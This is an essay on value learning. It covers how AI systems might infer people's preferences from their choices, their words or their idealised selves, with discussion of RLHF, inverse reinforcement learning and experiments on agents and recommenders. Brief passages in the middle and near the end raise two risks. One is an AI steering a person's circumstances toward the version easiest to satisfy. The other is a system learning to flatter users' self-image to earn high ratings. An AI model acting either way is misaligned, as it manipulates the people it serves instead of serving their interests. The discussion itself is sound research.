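# What people predict they would do, what they wish they would do, and what AI should learn from them

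## What a person would do, thinks they would do, and wishes they would do

Value learning is AI research that tries to have machines infer what people want from evidence, instead of having designers write the goal by hand. The evidence is mostly what people choose and what they say, and the two often disagree. People mispredict what they will do, and they also act in ways they wish they didn't, sometimes knowing it at the time. A system that copies a person's choices can therefore pursue different goals from one that follows what the person says, and a system that estimates what the person would want after long reflection may differ from both. Economists, psychologists and philosophers were studying these gaps long before anyone trained a chatbot on human ratings, and they have given the word "preference" several meanings.

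An example from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want), helps to distinguish the meanings. X, who is comfortably off, says, "If I were poor, I would save." But if X were poor, X would spend. Suppose an AI system manages X's money and X loses their job. The system needs a reason to choose between holding money back, in line with what X said, and releasing it, in line with what X will in fact try to do.

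### Four things to know about X

An AI could set out to learn any of the following.

- *Actual conduct* is what X does in the situation. Poor X spends.
- *Self-prediction* is what X thinks X would do. Comfortable X expects to save.
- *Reflective preference*, or *wish* for short, is what X wants on stepping back to consider the matter. Comfortable X probably wishes to be a saver, though the words "I would save" leave that open.
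- *Idealised preference* is what X would want after a specified improvement in information, reasoning or self-control. Nobody can read it off the example, because the example specifies no improvement.

X's spending is not unusual. People with fewer resources more often take a smaller sum now over a larger one later, as Columbia Public Health reported of a 2022 study. But what X would do if poor depends on how X became poor, even though conduct looks like the one hard fact here. A hospital bill, a drinking problem and a failed business could each empty X's account and leave X with different habits. The problem is worse if the AI can influence which of these happens, because it could then help produce the version of X who is easiest to satisfy.

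Idealised preference depends on an idealisation procedure, the rule that turns the actual X into the better-informed or more reflective X whose wants count. Give X more self-control and change nothing else, and X perhaps saves. Give X accurate information about poverty and the answer may flip. *Take the money now or later?* (2023), a report on research that the American Psychological Association published, describes evidence that people short of money put the short term first only when scarcity threatens their more immediate needs. An X who knew what an eviction costs might well endorse paying the rent over building up savings. (Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at, applies a procedure of this kind to humanity as a whole.)

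If we skip the procedure and ask X once X is poor, X will know the situation, which comfortable X does not, but may have adapted to it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, notes that people who live with poverty or discrimination may lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. We could also ask a later X, looking back. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when judging it from their preferences at the end of the period. The answer then depends on when the period ends. For example, X might regret the spending after one year and be glad of it after ten.

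Any two of the conduct, the prediction, the wish and the idealised preference can differ. In Armstrong's version, X mispredicts their own conduct. If X knew themselves better and said "I would spend, and I would hate it", the prediction would match the conduct, but the wish would match neither. If instead the money went on overdue rent and a well-informed X would approve, the conduct would match the idealised preference, but comfortable X's prediction and wish would not. If the money went on lottery tickets, the idealised preference would probably match the wish rather than the conduct.

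A false prediction and an unfulfilled wish are different failures. Someone who predicts wrongly can correct the mistaken belief without changing what they do. Someone with an unfulfilled wish may have no false beliefs, and resolving the problem means changing their conduct or circumstances, or giving up the wish. Philosophers often illustrate this second problem with Professor Procrastinate. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) describes him as predicting that he will not write a review he has strong reason to write, and his prediction is accurate.

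An accurate forecast can also change what it makes sense to do about a wish. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes someone who would like to phone their mother on Mother's Day, but only if they can be kind, and who has good reason to predict that they will end up saying something cruel. Arguably they should not call, even though a better person would. Similarly, a savings account with a penalty for early withdrawal suits X if X will leave the money alone, but if X will withdraw it early, X is better off without the account, however sincerely X wishes to save. So an AI that wants to help needs to know X's wish to know what to aim for, and it needs a forecast of what X will do, which may well not be X's own, to choose a means that works.

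A study of real savers shows how hard it can be to tell which failure has occurred. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2002), in *Defined Contribution Pensions*, surveyed employees of a large US food company and matched 195 usable responses to the company's pension records. Of every 100 respondents, 68 said they were saving too little, 24 of those planned to raise their contributions in the next few months, and 3 of the 24 did so within four months of the survey. Respondents judged their current saving accurately, in that those who said they saved too little were contributing 5.8% of their income on average, against 9.0% for those who thought their rate about right. Choi and colleagues warn that it is unclear what people mean when they say they save too little or intend to save more. The 21 who did not raise their contributions made a false prediction if they were forecasting, or had an unfulfilled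 wish if they were expressing a hope.

### Where the evidence comes from and what it is about

Economists usually sort the evidence by its source instead. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from a person's choices, and a *stated preference* is one that the person reports in words. These terms don't specify what the evidence shows about the person, and treating "revealed versus stated" as "what people really want versus what they claim to want" causes much confusion. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the terms to language models, describes stated preferences as tending to reflect "ideals, intentions, or socially desirable responses", which are three different things. Choices are just as mixed, as X's case shows.

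| What the evidence is about | From choices (revealed) | From words (stated) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual conduct | Poor X spends this month's income | "I spent it," X reports afterwards |
| Self-prediction | Comfortable X turns down a cheap overdraft, expecting never to need one | "I would save" |
| Reflective preference | X puts money into an account that X cannot open for a year | "I would want to save" |
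| Idealised preference | X hires a debt adviser and follows the advice | "I would want whatever I'd choose if I understood debt" |

The bottom row contains clues at best, because the improved X does not exist and so cannot choose or speak. Even the simpler rows need interpreting. In a variant of the example, X says that if they were poor, they would have their personal accountant make the best savings plan for poor people. This self-prediction contains a factual mistake, since poor people seldom have personal accountants. An AI can disregard the accountant and keep X's apparent wish for a sound plan.

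Stated preferences depend heavily on how the question is worded. If asked "What would you do?", X might answer "spend it". If asked "What would you want to do?", X might answer "save it". If asked "What should you do?", X might answer "send it to my sister, who has children to feed". X can be sincere all three times. The last answer is a judgement of what is right, which X may not much want to live up to.

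Psychologists have tested some of these wordings against each other, mostly with moral dilemmas. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 240 students scenarios such as sacrificing one person to save five. After each one, the students answered both "Is it acceptable to...?" and "Would you...?" They called the sacrifice acceptable 43% of the time but said they would carry it out 51% of the time. When the victim was a parent, sibling or child, the gap reversed: they called the sacrifice acceptable 38% of the time but said they would carry it out 30% of the time. Because the gap can go in either direction, an AI could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Both questions were also about imaginary cases, so the answers don't measure what the students would do in real ones.

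Other results suggest that the question's wording can matter, but how much depends on the case. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, a small experiment from 2017, answers to "Is it morally acceptable?" and "Would you do it?" did not differ significantly. However, participants who acted out the dilemma in a simulation chose the sacrifice more often than others judged it acceptable. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, reports that the wording has inconsistent effects overall, but that the differences are more systematic when researchers separately measure how much consequences, moral norms and a general reluctance to act influence people's answers.

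The word "want" is itself ambiguous. Lituchi and Bazerman (2002), in *What we want to do versus what we think we should do*, found that people's behaviour is closer to what they want to do than to what they think they should do. But their example of a "want" is the urge to splurge on one more purchase while in credit card debt, which is a momentary desire and close to the opposite of a reflective preference. An answer to "What does X want?" could describe either, and it would take a follow-up question ("now, or when you think about it?") to find out which. Questions about the future have a similar problem. Tanner and Carlson (2009), in *Unrealistically Optimistic Consumers*, found that people's estimates of how often they would exercise next week did not differ from their estimates for an ideal world, so their predictions look more like wishes.

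### Wanting to want something else

So far X's wish has been about what X does. People also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing not to want a cigarette. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act, and *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

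Frankfurt illustrates the last distinction with a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them better. The doctor does not want to take the drug, and might sensibly arrange to have no access to it. This is a second-order desire without the corresponding volition, so an AI that heard "I want to want the drug" and supplied it would have misunderstood.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict is closer to X. This addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, hates the addiction and struggles against it, and wants the desire to refrain to win, but it always loses. Frankfurt contrasts this addict with a *wanton* addict, who has the same physical condition and takes the same drug but has no view about which desire should win. Course notes from Pomona College describe a third case from the essay, a willing addict who is delighted with the addiction.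 An AI that had only a record of their drug-taking would find the same revealed preference in all three, although the unwilling addict would welcome help to stop, the willing addict would resent it, and the wanton has never considered the matter. Poor X, who may be spending in distress or without thinking, presents the same problem on a smaller scale.

That doesn't mean the higher-order desire should win whenever the two conflict. Watson objects that higher-order desires are "simply further desires", with no special authority unless the person identifies with them in turn, and points out that the citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions too. If X grew up in a household that treated every purchase as a disgrace, X's wish not to want things may be what most needs questioning. A meta-preference is evidence about what X cares for, but an AI needs a further reason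 to let it overrule X's other preferences.

### How an AI learns a preference

To act on any of this, a machine needs it expressed in numbers. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces alignment research's reliance on these concepts to economics. Their use is justified by a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human preferences keep drifting and respond to how a screen displays the options, so the conditions hold only roughly. The mathematics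 does not determine which of the four contents the numbers describe.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and works back to the goal, or "reward function", that would explain it. Say that poor X has £100 to divide between this month and next, and that X's utility is

$$\ln(\text{now}) + w \ln(\text{later})$$

where $w$ is the weight X gives to next month. The logarithms mean that each extra pound matters less than the one before. A person with this utility function does best by spending $100/(1+w)$ pounds now. The AI sees X spend £80 and keep £20, and it infers that $w = 0.25$. Comfortable X, who says they would keep back half, sounds like someone with $w = 1$. The sum is correct in both cases. But the figure of 0.25 describes what X wants only if X is spending as X wants to spend, and that is the very thing in doubt.

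*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a standard method for training chatbots using people's ratings of outputs. It suits tasks where nobody can write down the right answer. Lambert's example is two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no fact about which is better, but a reader can still pick one. First, people say which of two outputs they prefer. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a program that scores outputs, so that the outputs people preferred tend to score higher. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

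The second step commonly uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If output A has score $r_A$ and output B has score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose X's chatbot drafts two replies to a question about money troubles. Reply A advises putting some money aside first, and reply B advises clearing the overdue bills first. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Fitting estimates the gap between the scores from people's choices, so if 73 people out of 100 choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1. Scores of 12 and 11 would fit equally well, because the formula uses only the gap.

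The 73 people may have had different reasons for their choice. One might predict that they would save, another might wish they were the sort of person who does, and a third might find reply A better written, but the formula counts them all the same way. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) offers some evidence on how often values affect such choices. It uses chatbot conversations about values or controversial subjects in which users chose between replies and explained their choices in their own words. Users explicitly cited agreement with their values in only 11.4% of the explanations, and this share did not rise steadily as the difference between the values expressed in the two replies grew. Values may also influence users who never mention them, so 11.4% probably underestimates their influence.

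## Learning preferences from choices and from words

An AI that looks after X's money could learn what X wants by studying how X spends or by asking. Good arguments support both methods, and neither needs a theory of what a wiser X would say. Two recent experiments tested versions of these methods on people. One favours learning from choices and the other favours asking people about their ideals, but the researchers measured success so differently that both results can be right.

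### Why economists start from choices

Paul Samuelson, the American economist who founded revealed preference theory in 1938, wanted to explain consumer demand without relying on introspection. Economists had already stopped claiming to measure how much satisfaction a person gets from a good. They worked instead with curves showing which combinations of goods a person finds equally attractive. Samuelson pointed out that if introspection can't measure satisfaction, many people will doubt that it can establish which combinations are equally attractive. By contrast, anyone can observe purchases and prices.

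Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain how to infer preferences from purchases. A consumer who buys bundle A when a different bundle B was no more expensive reveals a preference for A over B. This inference is only useful if the consumer's choices are consistent, so Samuelson added the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which requires that someone who reveals a preference for A over B never reveals a preference for B over A.

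Suppose bundle A is four coffees and two teas, and bundle B is two coffees and four teas. In week one a coffee costs £2 and a tea £1, so A costs £10 and B costs £8. X buys A. B was affordable, so X has revealed a preference for A. In week two the prices swap, so that A costs £8 and B costs £10, and X buys B. Now X has revealed a preference for B, and no fixed ranking of the two bundles can explain both purchases. Writing $p_1 \cdot A$ for the cost of A at week one's prices, and so on, a person who buys A in week one and B in week two violates the axiom when

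$$p_1 \cdot A \ge p_1 \cdot B \quad \text{and} \quad p_2 \cdot B \ge p_2 \cdot A$$

Inferring preferences requires knowing prices as well as purchases. If coffee had instead risen to £3 in week two while tea stayed at £1, A would have cost £14 and B £10. Someone who spent their £10 budget on B would have revealed nothing about whether they preferred it to A, because they could not have afforded A.

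The weak axiom compares bundles two at a time, so it can miss a cycle in which a shopper reveals a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened it to rule out such cycles. In 1967 Sydney Afriat dealt with the case an AI would face, a limited list of past purchases. Afriat proved that if the list passes a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's test, there is a utility function according to which every purchase was the best the person could afford. If the list fails, there is no such function, apart from trivial ones that rank everything equally. A consistent shopper's receipts can therefore be turned into a utility function for a machine to maximise, although usually many functions would fit the same receipts.

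One reason to learn from people's choices rather than from conversation is that people can usually say something without giving anything up. In Choi and colleagues' pension survey, few of the employees who said they planned to raise their contributions in the near future had done so four months later, so an adviser with only the survey would have badly misjudged their savings. People also adjust what they say to suit the listener. And choices can combine considerations that the chooser couldn't list. Someone who takes a flat after a ten-minute viewing has weighed the light, the noise and the length of the commute against the rent, but might not be able to say how much each one counted. Learning from choices also has a moral appeal, because an AI that follows someone's choices never has to decide that they are wrong about their own life.

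The consistency test is harder to apply in practice than the coffee example suggests. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, notes that people like variety, so one purchase may be the wrong unit to look at. But if an observer watches for longer, the person's tastes may change, which looks just like inconsistency. X may have had enough coffee by week two, and the quickest way to find out would be to ask.

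### The case for asking

People can describe aims that their past choices don't show. Suppose X has always lived alone and is about to have a child. X's past spending doesn't show what X wants for a nursery or parental leave, but X can say, "I want to work part-time next year, so keep six months' rent in cash." X can also rank options that X will never get to choose between, such as different uses of X's savings if X falls into a coma.

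People can also say that they wish they acted differently. If X orders a takeaway most evenings, an AI that sees only the orders will conclude that X loves takeaways and suggest more. X might well accept the suggestions, which would seem to confirm the AI's mistake. X could correct it at once by saying, "Stop suggesting these, I'm trying to cook." Frankfurt's unwilling addict could likewise say that he hates his addiction, which no record of his drug-taking would show.

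What people choose also depends on what they believe. If X opens a savings account believing it has no fees, and it turns out to have large ones, X hasn't revealed a liking for fees. Critics of revealed preference argue from cases like this that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without knowing something about the chooser's mind, which is what the theory was supposed to avoid. Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) replies that theorists must include a little psychology in their description of the options, so that what X chose was "an account that X takes to be free", but they can still treat a preference as a pattern in behaviour. This may well save the theory, but it is less help to someone building an assistant, because the assistant still has to find out what X took the account to be, and X's behaviour at the bank won't always show it.

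This reflects a disagreement about what a preference is. Dietrich and List (2016) argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that preferences are real states of a person, comparable to the electrons that physicists infer without seeing. If they are right, X's purchases and remarks are both evidence of the same hidden state, either can mislead, and how far to trust each is a practical question. If a preference is only a pattern in choices, X's remarks matter only insofar as they help predict what X will choose. A builder who takes this second view must disregard X's complaint about takeaways unless it suggests that X will stop ordering them.

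### Sen's objection and what a defender of choices can say

In *Rational Fools*, Sen mainly criticises economists for making it true by definition that people pursue their own interests. They declare that whoever chooses x over y prefers x, and then define the person's utility as a number that is higher for whatever the person prefers. Under these definitions, anyone who chooses consistently maximises their own utility, whether they are a single-minded egoist or a "raving altruist". Sen adds that economists aren't the only ones who read people's attitudes from their choices. An English literature exam that Sen took in Calcutta asked candidates to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, and then asked, "Whom would you choose?"

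Sen argues that the approach assumes too little, because choice is not the only source of information about preference and welfare. It also assumes too much, he says, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and the person's own welfare may be just one of them. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes his complaint that economists use a single preference ordering (a ranking of options from best to worst) to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral opinions and actual choices. Sen concludes that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

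The important case for Sen is *commitment*, in which a person knowingly chooses something that leaves them worse off than another option would. Suppose X gives £50 to a strike fund because X thinks it is right, despite getting no warm feeling from it and having other uses for the money. X would have been better off keeping the £50, so an AI that took the gift as a sign of what makes X's life go better would be mistaken. Now suppose that X keeps the £50 and feels ashamed. This time X's choice matches X's welfare, but an AI that saw only the choice would miss the commitment X still has.

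The economist John Harsanyi had proposed one solution, which is to give each person two orderings, one personal and one moral. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), an essay on Sen's proposal, reports the objection that this offers no guidance when the two orderings conflict. Sen suggests a ranking of rankings instead. X might think it best to be someone who puts the strike fund first, next best to be someone who gives when it's easy, and worst to be someone who never gives, even though X is actually the second sort of person. This resembles Frankfurt's second-order desires, except that X ranks whole sets of priorities instead of single desires.

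A defender of choices can reply that a preference ordering only needs to describe what people choose, leaving welfare and morality to others. That position is coherent, and it is enough for a supermarket forecasting sales. But it is a problem for anyone building an AI to serve X, because it gives up the claim that X's choices show what would serve X.

The defender can answer more boldly that commitments do show up in choices if the observer looks at enough of them. If X gives to the strike fund only when colleagues are watching, X probably wants their approval. If X also gives anonymously, commitment is the better explanation. Choices can even be evidence of a ranking of rankings, as when someone blocks gambling sites on their own phone. This answer seems right, and it means that Sen's argument counts more against reading too much into single choices than against learning from choices at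 all. But the observer can learn this way only if the revealing situations occur. X may never have had a chance to give anonymously, or may be committed to the strike and have no money to give. An AI that has to act before such situations occur may have to rely on what X says. It is harder to say whether even an unlimited record of X's behaviour could separate X's motives.

### Choices against written instructions

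These arguments are theoretical. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI agent learns more about people's preferences over gambles from their choices or from their words. They begin with the example of a traveller who asks an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The traveller didn't think to rule out such a layover, but the agent might have learned from past bookings that they would object to it.

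The subjects were 267 adults in the United States. Each first made 13 choices between two lotteries. Two of the 13 pairs were easy (one lottery was plainly better, or paid much more on average), five were hard, and six came from a family of problems known for producing inconsistent choices. Each subject then wrote a prompt, in their own words, telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries on their behalf. They could look back at their 13 choices while writing, and had to stay on the screen for at least a minute. Afterwards they chose for themselves in 13 new pairs similar to the first set.

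Ellis and Huang set up two agents for each subject, both running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received the subject's 13 earlier choices and the other received the subject's prompt. Both then predicted the subject's choices in the new pairs. A random draw decided whether a subject's bonus depended on their own choices or on an agent's, so subjects had reason to choose carefully and to write a prompt that an agent could use. When subjects made the later choices, they didn't know that the researchers would use those choices to score the agents. Otherwise, they might have tried to make their agents look good.

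The table shows how often the agents' predictions matched the later choices, with some comparisons that Ellis and Huang ran.

| What Claude knew about the subject | Later choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 74% and 71% is small but statistically reliable, and choices did better than prompts for easy, hard and inconsistency-prone pairs alike. Over 13 questions, the agent with the choices got about 9.6 right and the agent with the prompt about 9.2. An agent that knew nothing about the subject got about 8.5, so most of the success came from guessing what people in general would do. But the choices added nine percentage points to that baseline, and the prompts only six. Two choices from the hard pairs, or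 two from the inconsistency-prone pairs, were enough to match the average prompt. Claude doesn't seem to have learned more from the choices than a standard economic model did. Fitted to the same 13 choices, the model matched 75% of the later ones, statistically no different from Claude's 74%.

Ellis and Huang think the subjects' prompts fell short because people find their preferences hard to put into words. Their best evidence is that the prompts Claude wrote scored 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the 74% for the choices themselves, so words can evidently convey the information. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters against the subjects' 239 and used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often, while the subjects favored "highest" and "chance". But Claude wrote its prompts from the 13 choices, so the result doesn't show that the subjects could have stated this information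 themselves. The result also depended on which model wrote the prompts. When Ellis and Huang repeated the work with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT's prompts scored 71%, no better than the subjects' own, though GPT reached 74% when it used Claude's prompts.

They also checked whether the gap between choices and prompts was smaller for subjects whose prompts resembled Claude's. It was, but the resemblance accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the gap. Each subject also had only one attempt at writing a prompt. An assistant that could ask "How small a chance of the big prize would you still go for?" might have learned a good deal more from the same person.

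The average hides wide variation. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, prompts for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Part of the difference lay in how often a subject fell into the inconsistencies that some of the pairs invited. In one such problem, a subject first chooses between a smaller prize for certain and an 80% chance of a larger prize, and then between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Writing $u(M)$ and $u(H)$ for the utilities of the smaller and larger prizes, and giving no prize a utility of zero, someone who maximises expected utility prefers the smaller prize in the first pair if

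$$u(M) > 0.8\,u(H)$$

and in the second pair if

$$0.25\,u(M) > 0.2\,u(H)$$

These are the same condition, so that person would go for the same prize both times. Yet people often take the certain prize in the first pair and switch to the larger prize in the second. (The pattern is a relative of the paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.)

For subjects who showed no such inconsistencies, the choices and the prompt did about equally well. Each additional inconsistency was associated with a match rate 4.1 points lower for the prompt and 2.6 points lower for the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more inconsistencies have preferences with more parts, which are harder to describe, but that they can combine those parts when choosing without having to name them. The result is some evidence for the same claim in the earlier argument about the ten-minute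 flat viewing.

Subjects were bad at telling which method suited them. Before the second set of lotteries, each picked one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that did better, which is not reliably different from chance. The problem was wrong expectations rather than carelessness, since 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. Those who trusted their prompt expected it, on average, to do better than their choices, but on average it did worse. So a builder can't rely on users to pick the better method through a setting that offers "learn from what I do" or "learn from what I tell you".

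For now, the model's developer may be deciding, without saying so, whether an agent follows the choices or the prompt when they conflict. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both and they conflicted, the agent followed the prompt 67% of the time on Claude and 49% of the time on GPT. They attribute this to differences in how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

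All these match rates measure agreement with what subjects chose later. That suits a study of prediction, but it doesn't show whether subjects endorsed their choices, and it gives some advantage to the agent that saw the earlier choices. Suppose someone misreads small probabilities in both sets of lotteries. The agent that learned from the first set may reproduce the mistake and be scored as correct. Now suppose someone writes, "I always chase the jackpot, please be more careful than I am." An agent that obeys will lose points each time the subject goes on to chase the jackpot. The scores don't distinguish this subject, who has explained clearly what they want, from one who can't write a clear instruction. There may have been few such people, since gambling for a small bonus isn't very tempting. Ellis and Huang mention that the problem is harder when people are drawn to immediate rewards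 or want to look good, because their true preferences may then be unclear.

### Actual wants against ideal ones

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommendation systems for news feeds, one aimed at what people want to read and the other at what they wish they wanted to read.

Khambatta and colleagues started by showing 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each one, participants answered "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" on a 100-point scale. They also rated how likely they were to read it right away and to save it for later. The researchers set aside ten of the articles as possible recommendations, chosen because their actual and ideal ratings tended to differ. They then trained random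 forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a person's actual and ideal ratings of those ten from the person's "read now" and "save for later" ratings of the other 42.

A new group of 6,488 people then rated the 42 posts, and the system recommended one of the ten articles to each of them. Each person randomly received either the article the system predicted they would most actually want to read, the one it predicted they would most ideally want to read, or a random one. Both kinds of tailored recommendation beat the random ones on every measure. The two tailored systems often picked the same article, so Khambatta and colleagues compared them using the 2,504 people for whom they would have picked different ones. For instance, the system aimed at ideals was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance, while the other was more likely to recommend a story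 about a paternity scandal.

| Measure (7-point scale unless marked) | Aimed at actual preference | Aimed at ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
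| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

So people were less inclined to click on the articles that matched their ideals and enjoyed them less, but they thought better of those articles and of the service that offered them. All the differences in the table are statistically reliable, and Khambatta and colleagues had predicted the direction of each.

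In the group whose recommendations matched their ideals, 40% chose the recommended article. The other 60% chose to read one that the researchers would pick at random from a set of ten. Participants knew that they would have to read something. In the end everyone had to read the recommended article, so the researchers could compare reactions across all participants, not just those who had wanted to read it. They found no sign that the benefits were limited to people who had chosen the article. But a real platform can't make its users read anything, and a user who skips the article on pensions doesn't benefit from it.

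Khambatta and colleagues used questions to measure both "actual" and ideal preferences, asking people what they were inclined to read and what they wished they were inclined to read. Ellis and Huang did roughly the reverse, comparing choices and written prompts as ways of conveying whatever leads people to pick one lottery over another. Khambatta and colleagues' result therefore doesn't contradict Ellis and Huang's or show that words are better than choices. Someone could accept both results and build a system that asks people about their ideals and watches them to learn the rest.

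The system aimed at ideal preference was also better at its task than the system aimed at actual preference. Khambatta and colleagues could check the predictions against the first group of participants' own ratings. Where the recommendations would have differed, the article picked for ideal preference scored 15 points higher on the ideal question than the other article, while the one picked for actual preference scored only 4 points higher on the actual question. A large platform with years of clicks to learn from would presumably predict actual preferences much better, and might open a wider gap in clicks and enjoyment than this experiment did. It could also learn people's ideals better if it asked about them.

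### What counts as success

Ellis and Huang scored their experiment by what people went on to choose. By that measure, the system aimed at actual preferences wins in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, by 52% to 40%. The recommendations look better or worse depending on whether success means choosing an article or approving of it, and more data of either kind will not show which measure is right.

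Scoring an AI by a person's later choices assumes that those choices are good evidence of what the person wants. That is reasonable when someone is picking between lotteries with the odds on the screen and no particular temptation, but much less so when someone is scrolling through headlines at midnight and may be clicking on impulse.

Scoring recommendations by how people feel afterwards assumes that the feeling tracks a benefit. Khambatta and colleagues' results leave some room for doubt about this. People whose recommendation matched their ideals gave it higher ratings for making them better off than the other group gave theirs, by 0.69 points before reading and 0.71 points after. People may be good judges of what an article will do for them, or they may think of finance tips as improving and paternity scandals as trash, and have given the same opinion twice. Checking whether anyone's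 finances improved would help to distinguish these explanations. The second would be a serious problem for an AI that learned from such ratings, because it could get high ratings by recommending whatever flatters people's self-image, much as a chatbot can learn to flatter its users.

Asking people how much they would pay puts a figure on their approval, so it seems like a compromise between studying their choices and studying their words. Participants said they would pay 35 cents a month more for ideals. But no money changed hands, and in a pilot study almost half the participants said they would pay nothing. Economists who, like Samuelson, infer preferences from choices would want data on actual subscriptions.

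Both yardsticks also depend on what people understand at the time. For example, when the subject took the certain prize in the first pair of lotteries and gambled on the larger one in the second, Ellis and Huang's agents had to learn from those two choices as they stood. If someone had shown the subject that the second pair was the first with both chances divided by four, the subject might have wanted to change one of the choices, and an AI that had learned from both would need to know which one.

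## Taking the informed and reflective self as the standard

The AI could resolve the conflict between the two lottery choices by working out which one the subject would keep after seeing how the pairs are related. That would be an idealised preference, and many economists and philosophers think idealised preferences are the ones that matter when we try to help someone. They don't regard this as overruling the person. An assistant that steers X away from the savings account X wrongly believes is free serves an aim X already has.

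### "True" preferences and full information

John Harsanyi gave the best-known version by an economist in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). A person's *manifest* preferences are those shown in their behaviour, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. A person's *true* preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought that society should try to satisfy people's true preferences.

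Harsanyi also held that the only test of what is good for a person is what that person wants. These views are consistent because, for Harsanyi, a preference is mistaken only if it conflicts with something the person wants more deeply. If X would still choose a risky investment after learning everything about it, nobody else can call it bad for X. Harsanyi separately excluded sadism, envy and malice from the preferences that society should count, because well-informed people may still have them.

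The philosopher Richard Brandt applied a similar test to desires. According to *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moment. A smoker can know the death rates and still want cigarettes, but might want them less after picturing a cancer ward at every reach for the packet. Nobody may praise, threaten or persuade the person during the process, because Brandt wants only the facts to change the desire. He expected the process to weaken desires that began in certain ways, such as a fear of all dogs that began with one bad dog, or a craving for money that began with a deprived childhood.

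Picturing a fact vividly can also change a desire without correcting any mistake. Allan Gibbard, another philosopher, suggested that someone who vividly pictured their companions' digestion might lose the wish to eat in company. The picture would be accurate, but the original wish was not a mistake. An AI using Brandt's test would need a way to separate facts that count against a desire from facts that merely put people off, and the test doesn't provide one.

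Peter Railton's account in *Moral Realism* (1986) centres on Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and surroundings and can reason and imagine without limit. Railton then asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if Lonnie-Plus were about to take Lonnie's place, and the answer is clear fluids.

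Railton thinks facts about Lonnie's body make clear fluids good for him and also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. An AI that can diagnose dehydration therefore doesn't have to simulate Lonnie-Plus. Railton also thinks people can move towards what is good for them by trial and error. If Lonnie drinks something clear and feels better, he may want it next time. So an AI has some reason to trust habits that a person has had many chances to revise, and less reason to trust what the person does in a new situation.

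### Asking the ideal self for advice

Lonnie-Plus may want Lonnie to do something that Lonnie-Plus would not do himself, because becoming ideal changes a person's situation. For example, Lonnie has a good reason to see a doctor, but Lonnie-Plus doesn't need to because he already knows what is wrong. If Lonnie ought to do whatever Lonnie-Plus would do, he ought to avoid the doctor, which is absurd.

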